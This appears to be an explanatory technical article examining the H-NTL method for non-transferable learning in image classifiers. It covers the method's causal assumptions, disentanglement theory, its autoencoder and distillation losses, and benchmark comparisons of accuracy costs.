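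Hong and colleagues include the independence condition to prevent harm to source predictions. But that harm comes from the weights that the two domains share during training, and independence between two vectors doesn't measure it. MMD, the distance that the original method increases, doesn't measure independence. The rolls of two fair dice are independent, but the MMD between them is zero because they have the same distribution.

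The definition also doesn't single out style. A network that gives every target picture the same vector satisfies both conditions, because a constant is independent of everything. Hong and colleagues tried something close to this, a model that assigns all target pictures to one extra class. From MNIST-M to MNIST, it reduced target accuracy to 9.5%, close to H-NTL's 9.9%. From CIFAR10 to STL10, at 64 pixels, it reduced target accuracy only to 22.0%, compared with 9.6% for H-NTL. Style may therefore be the better training target on harder pictures, but the definition doesn't explain why.

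A network that gave every picture in both domains the same vector would also meet the definition, so the definition needs a separate requirement for the source. In H-NTL, source representations should equal the content (N_s = C) and target representations should equal the style (N_t = S). Hong and colleagues say this approximately achieves optimal untransferability if style barely predicts the label in the target domain.

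### The coloured digits

To test whether the two errors occur, Hong and colleagues built a small problem with an obvious shortcut. The source domain was MNIST zeros and ones, with the zeros coloured red and the ones coloured green. The target domain was USPS zeros and ones, left uncoloured. Each domain had 400 training images, balanced between the classes, and 200 test images. Both methods used VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-13, starting from ImageNet weights.

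After training, Hong and colleagues turned the MNIST digits white and tested the models again. This is an intervention on style, because colour doesn't affect which digit a picture shows. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Coloured MNIST (source) | USPS (target) | Whitened MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 100.00% | 50.83% | 49.17% |
| H-NTL | 100.00% | 51.50% | 97.17% |

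Both methods look perfect while the digits are coloured. When the colour is removed, the original method's accuracy falls to chance, which is 50% with two classes, while H-NTL's drops by less than three points. Sampling error with 200 test pictures is only a few points, so the two methods clearly learned different things.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the original method learned "red means 0" and ignored the shapes. Another explanation fits the results equally well. In the training data, every coloured digit belongs to the source and every uncoloured digit to the target, so colour reveals the domain as well as the class. A network could correctly classify coloured digits by shape and fail on white ones because it treats them as digits from USPS, the target, which is roughly the behaviour non-transferable training is meant to produce.

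Swapping the colours would help to distinguish these explanations. A network that relies on colour would mislabel nearly every green zero and red one, whereas a network that recognises coloured digits by shape would label most of them correctly. Whitening can't distinguish them, because it both removes the colour cue and makes the digits resemble the target. Having only two classes makes the problem worse, since a network would score about 50% whether it guessed, always answered "0" or had lost its only cue.

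Which score is better also depends on which pictures count as source. In this experiment, Hong and colleagues count whitened MNIST digits as source pictures, on which the model should succeed. In their source-only version, they count source pictures with altered colours as target pictures and train the model to fail on them. By that rule, 49.17% would be the better score. An owner has to decide which changes of style the model should tolerate. If it tolerates too few, anyone able to alter the owner's pictures slightly could disable the model. Hong and colleagues call this a masquerade attack.

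The experiment does not include a result for ordinary training. A network trained only on red zeros and green ones can classify them by colour alone, so it might also score near 50% on white digits. In that case, the shortcut would come from the data, and the original method would only have failed to remove it. H-NTL may avoid the shortcut because it uses the labels of the USPS digits to learn their shapes, and colour does not distinguish those digits. The original method uses the same labels only to raise target error.

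One pair of domains with two classes is enough to show that the original method can fail when colour perfectly predicts both class and domain. It does not show how often the method fails on natural photographs, where backgrounds predict the class less reliably and no single cue identifies the domain.

### When style gives the class away

H-NTL hides the class of a target image only if the image's style is a poor predictor of its class. Hong and colleagues call this a weak relation between content and style. They assume it only for the target domain, so the relation can have any strength in the source domain, and they consider the assumption "always satisfied" in real-world scenarios.

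Even when H-NTL works as designed, a thief could repair the model if the style of the zoo pictures helps predict the animal. Suppose the zoo keeps camels in sandy enclosures and sheep in grassy paddocks, and that this holds for 90% of the pictures of each. A representation that captures the style of a zoo picture then reveals whether the ground is sand or grass, and a new classifier trained on that representation would be right 90% of the time. If the two classes are equally common, the label contains one bit of information, and the ground alone would supply 0.53 bits of it.

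Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard (2025) say such links between style and content are common in practice. Their paper, *CLEAR*, presents a method for removing them. In medical records, for instance, unequal access to care can tie a diagnosis to patients' demographic characteristics, even if the two would be unrelated in a representative sample. If the target domain were another hospital's scans, style could well predict the diagnosis.

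Hong and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that H-NTL's target accuracy always falls to chance. Even where it does, accuracy tests only the model's final predictions. A better test would train a new classifier on the target representations, using the true labels.

### Why pictures alone are not enough

The recipe also assumes that a network can separate content from style. Splitting data into its underlying factors is called disentanglement, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it is impossible in general from unlabelled data alone.

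A simple case shows why. Let content c and style s be single numbers, drawn independently from the same bell curve (a standard normal distribution). Now mix them:

$$c'=\frac{c+s}{\sqrt2},\qquad s'=\frac{s-c}{\sqrt2}$$

The new numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any process that makes pictures from c and s has a counterpart that makes the same pictures from c′ and s′. Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which pair is real, however many pictures there are. Locatello and colleagues extend this to any set of two or more independent continuous factors. They expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one.

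They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods designed to disentangle without labels. Random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without access to the true factors.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that favours the right answer. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this point and concludes that disentanglement needs explicit supervision, implicit supervision or inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others).

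### What labels guarantee

H-NTL trains two codes (vectors of numbers) with explicit supervision, one to predict the class and the other to predict the domain. Together, the codes must contain enough information to reconstruct the image.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows what labels can guarantee when a model exactly reproduces the joint distribution of pictures and labels. If the labels give the full value of the content, the content code won't change when the style changes, but the style code may still change when the content does.

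Their counterexample uses an angle as the content and a point in a disc as the style. The model's style code is the same point, rotated about the centre by an amount that depends on the angle. A disc looks the same after any rotation, so the model still matches the pictures and labels perfectly, even though its style code changes with the content. Labelling every aspect of style as well would rule this out, but H-NTL's domain label supplies at most one bit of information about style.

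For non-transferable learning, however, this failure is harmless. The rotated point is equally likely to be anywhere in the disc whatever the angle, so the style code alone contains no information about the content. The sandy enclosures are the opposite case, because the style code contains none of the animal's own features but still predicts the class correctly nine times in ten. H-NTL needs a style code that doesn't predict the class, and disentanglement is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

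In practice, content labels often achieve more than they guarantee. Across 864 models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, Shu and colleagues found that codes with one of the two properties usually also had the other. They attribute this to the models' inductive biases but don't explain it further.

### Isolating content with pairs of pictures

A stronger guarantee is available for pairs of pictures that share their content and differ in style, such as a photograph and a recoloured copy. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved that such pairs can isolate content without any labels. Hong and colleagues cite this work for their hidden confounder. One of its theorems concerns a feature extractor g that minimises

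$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2\big]-H\big(g(x)\big),$$

where x and x̃ are the two pictures in a pair and each number in g's output lies between 0 and 1. The first term is small when both pictures get the same code. H is the entropy of the codes, which is highest when they spread evenly over the available space.

If the code depended on colour, the pairs that differ in colour would have different codes, and the first term would be above its minimum. The same is true of every other style variable that can change within a pair. A constant code would also make the first term zero, but it would have the lowest possible entropy. The best solution therefore contains all the information about content and nothing else.

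The proof allows content to influence style, which suits the camels and their desert. In exchange, it requires that:

- each picture corresponds to exactly one combination of content and style, and changes smoothly with both;
- every style variable has some chance of changing within a pair, with all small changes possible;
- content and style vary continuously, which a class label does not;
- the trainer knows how many variables make up the content, has unlimited data and finds the best possible solution.

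Isolated content can still predict style if the two are related in the data. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict about 7% of the variation in style from the learned content code when all the variables were independent, and 80% when style depended on content. The code captured content almost perfectly in both cases, so the higher figure came from the dependence between style and content. Similarly, in H-NTL, even a perfect style code predicts the class if content and style are strongly related in the target domain.

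A second experiment is relevant to the source-only setting, where H-NTL creates its target pictures by altering source pictures. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered seven kinds of 3D object and trained on altered copies of the renderings. With colour distortion alone, a simple classifier could recover the object's class from the code 42% of the time. With small crops alone, the figure was 14%, which is chance for seven classes. With both, it was 100%. Changing hue or position directly in the rendering program also gave 100%. Operations on finished pictures don't correspond neatly to single style factors, and the choice of operations determines what ends up as content.

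H-NTL's class labels should stop the class from getting lost in this way, but they don't solve the problem of the background. A picture of a camel in the desert still shows the desert after blurring, sharpening, rotation and nearly all the other alterations. Because the desert also predicts the label, a network can treat it as content, and only the few pictures of camels on grass discourage this. The source-only version of H-NTL therefore has little protection against the shortcut that motivated the method.

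### Two domains without pairs

In the target-specified setting, H-NTL has two collections of images with no pairs between them. The proofs about isolating content using paired images don't cover this case. They also don't cover the style code, which H-NTL relies on in the target domain.

In *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) later proved a result that covers both codes. Earlier proofs for unpaired domains had required all factors to be independent of one another and at least 2d + 1 domains for a style with d dimensions (21 domains for ten dimensions). Shrestha and Fu need only two domains, provided that content and style are independent of each other, content has the same distribution in both domains, and the style distributions differ sufficiently.

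The last condition means, roughly, that every aspect of style is distributed differently in the two domains. If camels face left equally often in the park and the zoo, a network could treat the direction as content. The formal version requires every possible set of styles to differ in frequency between the domains. This is too strict to hold exactly, because some set containing both park-like and zoo-like styles is always equally common in both places.

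Requiring content and style to be independent is a problem for H-NTL, because its causal model links the two through a confounder. Yet its training pulls the content and style codes separately towards fixed bell-shaped distributions, which amounts to assuming independence. The training objective therefore leaves out the dependence that Hong and colleagues set out to handle.

Shrestha and Fu also cover the case where the number of content and style dimensions is unknown. Their method gives both codes more dimensions than they should need, then favours the style code that uses the fewest, to keep content out of it. H-NTL gives each code 256 dimensions and has no term that favours a style code using fewer of them.

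| Condition | Does H-NTL meet it? |
|---|---|
| Some supervision besides the pictures | Yes, class and domain labels |
| Labels for every aspect of style | No, only the domain |
| Pairs that share content and differ in style | In part: labels link pictures of the same class, and the source-only version creates altered copies, but training doesn't compare their codes directly |
| Every style variable changes while content stays the same | Depends on the data: it fails if all camels in both domains stand on sand |
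| Same distribution of content in both domains | Roughly, if the classes are equally common in both |
| Content and style independent | Not in the source, by its own causal model; approximately in the target, by assumption |
| No class information in the style code | Unproved |

The last of these matters most for non-transferability, but no term in H-NTL's objective enforces it. The style code must predict the domain and help reconstruct the picture, and a code that also recorded the animal would still do both. The objective discourages this because every departure from the bell-shaped distribution adds to the loss, so storing the class in both codes raises the loss unnecessarily.

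Sun and colleagues' method does include such a term. It makes the style codes of same-class pictures less alike and those of different-class pictures more alike, which reduces the information in the style code about the label. Applied to H-NTL's target pictures, it would also tend to remove the difference between sand and grass from the code wherever that difference predicted the animal. Hong and colleagues instead checked after training whether the style code predicted the class.

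## How is a model trained on content in one domain and style in the other?

H-NTL gets its content and style codes from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few hundred numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Once trained, the autoencoder acts as a teacher for a new network, the student, which is the only one the owner releases. The student learns to copy the class scores that one part of the teacher computes from the content code for source pictures and from the style code for target pictures.

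### The autoencoder

Two encoders receive the same picture. One produces the content code c and the other the style code s. A decoder rebuilds the picture from both codes, a class predictor computes the class from c alone, and a domain predictor computes the domain from s alone.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, each encoder contains a full copy of the network that the student will use as its feature extractor, such as VGG-13 for CIFAR10 and STL10. The decoder joins the two 256-number codes, turns them into a 2-by-2 grid and doubles the resolution five times to reach 64 by 64 pixels. Each predictor is a single linear layer, so it scores each class with a weighted sum of the 256 numbers in the code, plus a constant.

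The autoencoder is variational, which means that an encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each of the 256 numbers in a picture's code. The autoencoder then draws each number at random from the bell curve that its mean and variance define. Hong and colleagues chose this design because an ordinary autoencoder doesn't model how the hidden factors are distributed.

The training data are pictures from both domains, labelled by class and domain. The content encoder therefore learns to recognise camels in both the zoo and the wildlife park, which the student must not do.

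### Five terms in a lower bound

Training tries to raise log p(x,y,d), the log-probability that the model gives to a picture x together with its class y and domain d. Computing this exactly would mean adding up the contributions of every possible pair of codes. The encoders offer a shortcut, because their distribution q(c,s|x) concentrates on the codes that are plausible for the picture:

$$\log p(x,y,d)=\log\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(x,y,d,c,s)}{q(c,s|x)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y,d,c,s)}{q(c,s|x)}\right]$$

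The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 9, the first is ln 5 = 1.61 and the second is 1.10. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

Hong and colleagues then simplify it. The encoders infer c and s separately, the class depends only on c, and the domain depends only on s. With these simplifications, the bound splits into five terms:

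$$\text{ELBO}=-\text{KL}\big(q(c|x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)-\text{KL}\big(q(s|x)\,\|\,p(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}[\log p(y|c)]+\mathbb{E}[\log p(d|s)]+\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|c,s)]$$

| Term | Meaning | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| −KL(q(c\|x) ‖ p(c)) | Minus the distance of the content code's distribution from a standard bell curve | Keeps unnecessary information out of the content code |
| −KL(q(s\|x) ‖ p(s)) | The same for the style code | Keeps unnecessary information out of the style code |
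| 𝔼[log p(y\|c)] | Log-probability of the correct class, given the content | Puts the class into the content code |
| 𝔼[log p(d\|s)] | Log-probability of the correct domain, given the style | Puts the domain into the style code |
| 𝔼[log p(x\|c,s)] | Log-probability of the original picture, given both codes | Makes the two codes together describe the whole picture |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. For one number in a code, with mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An encoder that ignores the picture can keep this at zero by always outputting a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Moving the mean to 2 and shrinking the variance to 0.25 raises it to 2.32. Because encoding information about the picture increases this term of the loss, a code should hold only information that reduces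 the other terms by at least as much.

With ten equally common classes, the class term is ln 0.1, or −2.30, for blind guessing and 0 for certainty, so storing the class in the code can raise the term by at most 2.30. But a code that reveals the class also incurs an average KL penalty of at least 2.30, because the average KL term can't be smaller than the information the code carries about the picture. The gain in the class term alone therefore can't exceed the KL penalty.

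The reconstruction term has to make the difference, which it does if the animal's class helps the decoder rebuild the picture. The class term adds its 2.30 only if the class is stored in the content code, so training favors storing it there. Details such as which way a camel faces help only with reconstruction, so they could end up in either code.

In *DIVA*, Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues (2019) built a very similar autoencoder for the opposite purpose, recognising classes in domains that were absent from training. They used a third code for details that belong to neither the class nor the domain, such as the thickness of a digit's strokes. They also multiplied the domain and class prediction terms by large weights, 2,000 and 3,500 for rotated MNIST digits and 100,000 and 75,000 for pictures of blood cells. H-NTL's bound gives every term a weight of one, so the balance between prediction and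 reconstruction depends on whether the program sums or averages the errors over the 12,288 colour values in a 64-by-64 picture.

After training, Ilse and colleagues discarded the domain code and used the class code to classify pictures from every domain. Much the same method can therefore help a model transfer or stop it from transferring, depending on which code the final model uses.

### Copying the teacher

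In the second stage, H-NTL freezes the autoencoder and trains the student f with this loss:

$$L=\text{MSE}\big(f(x_s),\,h(c(x_s))\big)+\lambda_t\,\text{MSE}\big(f(x_t),\,h(s(x_t))\big)$$

Here x_s and x_t are source and target pictures, and c(x) and s(x) are the content and style codes of a picture x. The function h is the autoencoder's class predictor. MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between the student's class scores and the teacher's, before either network turns its scores into probabilities. The weight λ_t is 1 in all the main experiments. The autoencoder trains for 20 passes over the data and the student for 30.

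The second half of the loss applies the class predictor to style codes, although its weights were fitted to content codes. The 256 numbers in a style code represent something different, so the resulting ten scores (two for camels and sheep) vary with the picture's style and don't meaningfully predict the animal.

Take an invented example with two classes, in which the first score is for "camel" and the second for "sheep". From the style of a picture of a zoo camel, the teacher computes the scores (0.1, 0.0). The student starts out transferring well and gives (3, −1), which corresponds to a 98% probability of "camel". The error is

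$$\frac{(3-0.1)^2+(-1-0.0)^2}{2}=\frac{8.41+1}{2}\approx4.7$$

The gradient with respect to the student's scores is (2.9, −1.0), so training lowers the camel score and raises the sheep score. If each step could move the scores directly by a tenth of the gradient, they would change as follows:

| Step | Student's scores | Error | Probability of "camel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.00, −1.00) | 4.7 | 98% |
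| 10 | (1.11, −0.35) | 0.57 | 81% |
| 20 | (0.45, −0.12) | 0.07 | 64% |
| Limit | (0.10, 0.00) | 0 | 52% |

In real training, all pictures share the same weights, so the path is less smooth, but the aim is the same. The gradient shrinks as the student's scores approach the teacher's, unlike in methods that maximise error.

At the limit, the student still labels this picture "camel", because 0.1 is more than 0. Its accuracy falls because it mislabels sheep. If zoo sheep have the same style as zoo camels, the teacher gives them (0.1, 0.0) too, so the student also labels them "camel". With equal numbers of each, it is right half the time, which is chance.

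Low confidence alone would not protect the model if style revealed the class. If the zoo sheep were on grass and the zoo camels on sand, and the teacher's scores were (0.0, 0.1) for grass and (0.1, 0.0) for sand, the student would be only 52% confident about each picture but would still label all of them correctly.

On source pictures, the student learns to copy the teacher's useful scores. If the teacher scores a park camel (4, −2) based on its content and the student scores it (3, −1), the error is 1.0 and training makes the student more confident. This stage doesn't use the source labels, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

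H-NTL's theory concerns representations, but its loss compares only the final scores, so a student could satisfy the loss by changing only its last few layers. Hong, Xiang and Liu therefore class H-NTL as a method that acts on the outputs and has no term for the representation. Hong and colleagues provide some evidence that the representation also changes. In their two-dimensional maps of it, STL10 pictures lie apart from CIFAR10 pictures, and the STL10 classes are mixed together. But reducing a representation to two dimensions discards most of it, and a classifier trained on the full vectors might still tell the classes apart.

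Before training the student, the owner has to train two encoders, each about as large as the student's feature extractor. Hong and colleagues name this extra computation as the method's main limitation. Once trained, the student runs as fast as an ordinary model of the same size. The owner also has to keep the autoencoder secret, because its content encoder and class predictor together classify target pictures well.

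### Making a target domain from source pictures

When there is no target data, H-NTL makes an altered copy of each source image, gives the copy the same class label and assigns the copy to the target domain. Both stages then run as before.

The alterations come from RandAugment, a standard collection of image operations. Hong and colleagues list fifteen:

- Eight change colours or tones. Inverting replaces every pixel with its negative, for example, and solarising does so only for pixels above a certain brightness.
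- One adjusts sharpness, which can also blur the picture.
- Five change the geometry, by rotating the picture, shearing it in either direction or shifting it in either direction.
- One, called cutout, covers a random square with grey.

The main experiments use ten of the fifteen operations, chosen at random. Each picture gets one of the ten in each pass over the data, so the same camel might be solarised in one pass and rotated in the next. When Hong and colleagues varied the number of operations from one to twelve, source accuracy hardly changed, but with three or fewer, the model remained noticeably more accurate on the real target domain than with more.

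They treat every operation as an intervention on style that leaves content unchanged. This is reasonable for most of the colour operations, as long as colour doesn't define the class, as it would for ripe and unripe tomatoes. It is less convincing for rotation and cutout. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, and the grey square used in cutout can hide a camel's head or a whole digit. Smaller rotations and squares would usually leave the class recognisable, so whether an operation preserves content also depends on its settings.

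Von Kügelgen and colleagues define content as whatever an alteration leaves unchanged. By that definition, rotation can't change content, because anything it changes counts as style. H-NTL instead defines content as the cause of the label. The class counts as content under both definitions only if the alteration preserves the label.

Even when rotating a whole picture preserves the object's class, it moves any object that isn't at the centre. When von Kügelgen and colleagues rotated their finished renderings by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, the code kept little information about the object's position, and a simple classifier could recover the object's class from the code only 33% of the time. When they changed the rotation settings in the rendering program instead, the classifier recovered the class 100% of the time. Training on the rotated pictures could succeed by matching background colours,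 which survive a rotation, so the low class score doesn't mean that the rotated objects became unrecognisable.

In H-NTL's second stage, an alteration that destroys content does little harm. If a grey square covers the camel, it doesn't matter that the student fails on the picture. The first stage is more vulnerable, because the content encoder is trained to predict "camel" from a picture in which only the desert remains. This encourages it to rely on the background, the shortcut that H-NTL is meant to avoid.

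Mild alterations can make the student too sensitive to small changes, so that it fails when the park mounts a camera at a slightly different angle. Hong and colleagues measured source accuracy on unaltered pictures, so their figures don't include such failures.

### What the two codes contain

Hong and colleagues checked that the autoencoder separates content from style by feeding both codes to both predictors. The test used 1,000 pictures each from CIFAR10 and STL10.

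| Code | Class predictor | Domain predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 84% correct | Assigned between 34% and 64% of each class's pictures to the source |
| Style | Gave each class between 6% and 16% of its answers | At least 99.9% correct in each domain |

Hong and colleagues conclude that content predicts the class and not the domain, while style does the reverse. Their results directly support the claims that content predicts class and style predicts domain. Using content, the predictor correctly classified 93% of the pictures in its best class and 64% in its worst.

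The other two results are harder to interpret because they are not accuracies. For the style code, Hong and colleagues report how often the class predictor chose each class, but not how often it was right. The ten classes are about equally common, so a perfect predictor would also choose each about 10% of the time. Likewise, a perfect domain predictor would assign about half of each class to the source. The figures are therefore consistent with both chance and near-perfect prediction.

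The student's accuracy on STL10 shows that the class predictor can't reliably tell the class of a target picture from its style. The student learned to copy the scores that the class predictor computes from style, and its accuracy on STL10 is at chance. It would be much higher if those scores usually favoured the right class. There is no such check on whether content predicts the domain, but the student's failure on STL10 doesn't depend on whether it does.

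The test is also weak because it reuses a class predictor trained on content codes. A new predictor trained on style codes might find class information in numbers that the reused predictor gives little weight. If so, the codes would be less separate than the test suggests, though the student would not inherit all of that information because it copies only the reused predictor's scores.

Ilse and colleagues ran a stricter test on their autoencoder. They trained a new two-layer network to predict from the domain code whether a blood cell contained a malaria parasite, then tested it on a patient whose cells were left out of training, and repeated this for ten patients. The network did about as well as always giving the more common answer, or worse, while one trained on the class code scored between 88% and 97%. Even this test could miss a weak relationship between the domain code and infection,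 because the more common answer was right for 81% to 90% of each patient's cells.

### Removing content or style

Hong and colleagues also trained students with only half of the second-stage loss. The table shows source and target accuracy at 64 by 64 pixels, with the target domain known. For VisDA, the source is renderings and the target is photographs. For Office-Home, the source is product photographs and the target is clip art.

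| Training | CIFAR10 to STL10 | VisDA | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% / 67.6% | 93.4% / 35.6% | 75.6% / 31.6% |
| H-NTL without content | 10.8% / 9.8% | 8.9% / 8.2% | 1.9% / 1.2% |
| H-NTL without style | 87.9% / 72.4% | 94.8% / 36.2% | 77.6% / 39.1% |
| Full H-NTL | 87.6% / 9.6% | 94.6% / 8.2% | 76.4% / 6.7% |

The table labels the two reduced versions as the paper's main text does. An appendix swaps their descriptions, but the results fit only the main text's labels. Without the content half, the student has nothing to learn the classes from and performs at about chance on both domains.

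Without the style half of the loss, the student transfers better than an ordinary model. It gains 4.8 points on STL10 and 7.5 on clip art, but only 0.6 on VisDA, which is within the variation between runs. This is probably because the autoencoder is trained on labelled target pictures. Its content scores reflect features that identify the classes in both domains, and the student learns these features even though it trains only on source pictures. The first stage thus works as a form of domain adaptation, which the style half has to overcome.

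The source-only results fit this explanation, because in that setting the autoencoder has no real target pictures to learn from. Without the style half, the student scored 66.1% on STL10 and 31.6% on clip art, no better than ordinary training. On VisDA's photographs, it scored 24.2%, well below the ordinary model's 35.6%, although nothing in the student's loss rewarded failure. Hong and colleagues don't explain this drop.

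These tests show that both halves of the loss are necessary, but not that the student has to learn style on target pictures, because removing the style half also removes the only part of the loss that trains it to fail on them.

### Would something simpler work?

The method that puts every target picture in one extra class is much simpler. It only adds one output to an ordinary classifier and needs no autoencoder and no class labels for the target pictures. The table gives source and target accuracy for each method.

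| Source to target | Pixels | Extra class | H-NTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M to MNIST | 32 | 92.8% / 9.5% | 93.1% / 9.9% |
| SVHN to SYN-D | 32 | 87.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 9.2% |
| SYN-D to MNIST | 32 | 97.1% / 12.6% | 97.1% / 11.0% |
| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 32 | 81.3% / 50.2% | 80.6% / 28.1% |
| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 64 | 85.8% / 22.0% | 87.6% / 9.6% |
| VisDA | 32 | 91.4% / 10.9% | 91.7% / 8.1% |
| VisDA | 64 | 94.2% / 7.9% | 94.6% / 8.2% |
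| Office-Home | 32 | 64.2% / 8.6% | 65.6% / 5.5% |
| Office-Home | 64 | 72.2% / 6.6% | 76.4% / 6.7% |

The two target accuracies are within about three points of each other in seven of the nine rows. In the other two, which are for CIFAR10 and STL10, target accuracy stays far higher with the extra class, especially at low resolution. H-NTL also keeps four more points of source accuracy on Office-Home at 64 pixels, perhaps because its autoencoder learned from the target labels too.

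H-NTL's advantage seems to be greatest when the domains are hard to tell apart. In another experiment, the target domain was the source pictures with a patch added. With STL10 pictures and the faintest of three patches, the extra-class method classified 53.4% of the patched pictures correctly, against 16.7% for H-NTL. With the strongest patch, the figures were 15.9% and 9.0%. On CIFAR10, however, both methods reduced accuracy to about chance even with the faintest patch.

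Many of the extra-class scores are close to chance, probably because Hong and colleagues ignored the extra output when they scored the target pictures. If they had counted it, a network that put every target picture in the extra class would have had zero accuracy, since it would never give a correct label. Ignoring the extra output is a sensible test because a thief could delete it.

H-NTL's better results may also have a cause unrelated to style. Suppose a network gives a zoo camel scores of 3 for "camel", −1 for "sheep" and 12 for the extra class. The extra class then has a probability of 99.99%, so further training changes the scores very little. But if a thief deletes the extra output, the network predicts "camel". H-NTL's squared error would keep pulling the camel and sheep scores towards the teacher's values until little difference remained between them.

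One could test whether style matters by keeping H-NTL's training on source pictures and its squared error, but training the student to give every target picture the same scores, such as (0, 0). If that worked as well, the style code would be unnecessary. The nearest published comparison is with SOPHON, which can be set to train for equal class probabilities on target pictures. In the benchmark of Hong, Xiang and Liu, STL10 accuracy was 24.8% after SOPHON and 9.9% after H-NTL. But SOPHON also trains the network to resist fine-tuning, so the difference can't be attributed to style.

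## How much accuracy does the restriction cost?

The best methods lower source accuracy by a percentage point or less on datasets with about ten classes, but some methods lose nearly all of it on datasets with hundreds. The broadest evidence comes from NTLBench, a benchmark of five methods on nine image datasets, which Hong, Xiang and Liu published with their 2025 survey. With CIFAR10 and STL10, ordinary training scored 88.2% on the source domain and 65.7% on the target, while H-NTL scored 87.2% and 9.9%. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, ordinary training scored 45.6% on the source, H-NTL 33.3%, the original method 7.6% and CUPI-domain 0.8%.

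### Five methods on nine collections

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose their own pairs of domains, image sizes and settings. NTLBench fixes most of these. Every method trains a VGG-13 network on 64-by-64-pixel images for at most 50 passes over the data. Hong, Xiang and Liu randomly split each domain's images into 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. For each method, they tried five values around the published setting and kept the best one. They kept each method's original learning rate, batch size and optimiser.

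They listed the domains of each collection in order, paired each domain with the next one, and averaged the results. This covers only 26 of the 116 possible source-target pairs in the nine collections, or 35 if the last domain in each collection is also paired with the first.

Four of the collections are new here. RotatedMNIST contains MNIST digits rotated by different angles. PACS has seven classes in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four older photograph collections that share five classes, and TerraInc has pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at different sites. Each cell in the table gives source accuracy and then target accuracy, as percentages.

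| Collection | Ordinary | H-NTL | Original method | CUTI-domain | CUPI-domain | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sets | 97.7 / 56.0 | 97.5 / 9.6 | 95.6 / 12.2 | 97.0 / 9.5 | 96.7 / 8.8 | 95.2 / 9.9 |
| RotatedMNIST | 99.2 / 62.4 | 99.0 / 10.8 | 98.7 / 12.3 | 99.2 / 15.5 | 98.8 / 21.0 | 96.6 / 38.8 |
| CIFAR10 and STL10 | 88.2 / 65.7 | 87.2 / 9.9 | 83.9 / 9.9 | 85.1 / 10.7 | 86.0 / 11.3 | 69.5 / 24.8 |
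| VisDA | 86.8 / 37.7 | 86.5 / 8.6 | 82.0 / 10.9 | 85.3 / 8.9 | 84.6 / 8.2 | 77.3 / 10.9 |
| Office-Home | 66.4 / 36.9 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 11.6 / 2.3 | 45.9 / 17.6 |
| DomainNet | 45.6 / 9.9 | 33.3 / 2.1 | 7.6 / 1.4 | 14.0 / 2.0 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 30.1 / 2.5 |
| VLCS | 79.9 / 56.9 | 79.2 / 42.7 | 78.0 / 27.1 | 78.3 / 26.7 | 77.5 / 29.5 | 79.4 / 29.5 |
| PACS | 89.5 / 47.3 | 89.1 / 22.1 | 85.8 / 18.0 | 88.4 / 18.3 | 87.8 / 11.5 | 86.7 / 21.6 |
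| TerraInc | 93.6 / 14.9 | 88.4 / 14.6 | 90.0 / 8.8 | 87.9 / 0.8 | 82.4 / 1.3 | 88.8 / 7.1 |
| Average | 83.0 / 43.0 | 79.0 / 15.3 | 76.3 / 14.8 | 76.9 / 12.2 | 69.6 / 10.4 | 74.4 / 18.1 |

Office-Home and DomainNet have the largest effect on the averages. Without them, the average loss of source accuracy is 1.1 points for H-NTL, 2.0 for CUTI-domain, 3.0 for both the original method and CUPI-domain, and 5.9 for SOPHON. SOPHON's loss includes 18.7 points on CIFAR10 and STL10. Part of that may result from making the model resistant to fine-tuning, which this table doesn't measure.

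A small loss of source accuracy doesn't always mean the restriction worked well. On TerraInc, H-NTL lost 5.2 points of source accuracy, but target accuracy barely fell, from 14.9% to 14.6%. On VLCS, it kept almost all its source accuracy but still scored 42.7% on the target, where random guessing would score 20%. The 42.7% is hard to interpret because some VLCS classes are much more common than others, so a model that always predicted a common class could score well above 20%.

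The table gives no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a point or so between methods mean little.

### Many classes and small pictures

On Office-Home, the methods fail in different ways. The original method kept 64.8% accuracy on the source but still reached 32.4% on the target, close to the 36.9% of an ordinary model. CUPI-domain cut target accuracy to 2.3% but ruined source accuracy as well. The other three methods fall in between. CUTI-domain, for example, lost 9.7 points on the source and 19.1 on the target, which is a large loss of source accuracy for a model that is still right on the target about one time in six.

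DomainNet is a worse case, since there was little transfer to prevent. An ordinary model scores only 9.9% on the target domain. H-NTL lowered that by 7.8 points, but it also lowered source accuracy by 12.3 points.

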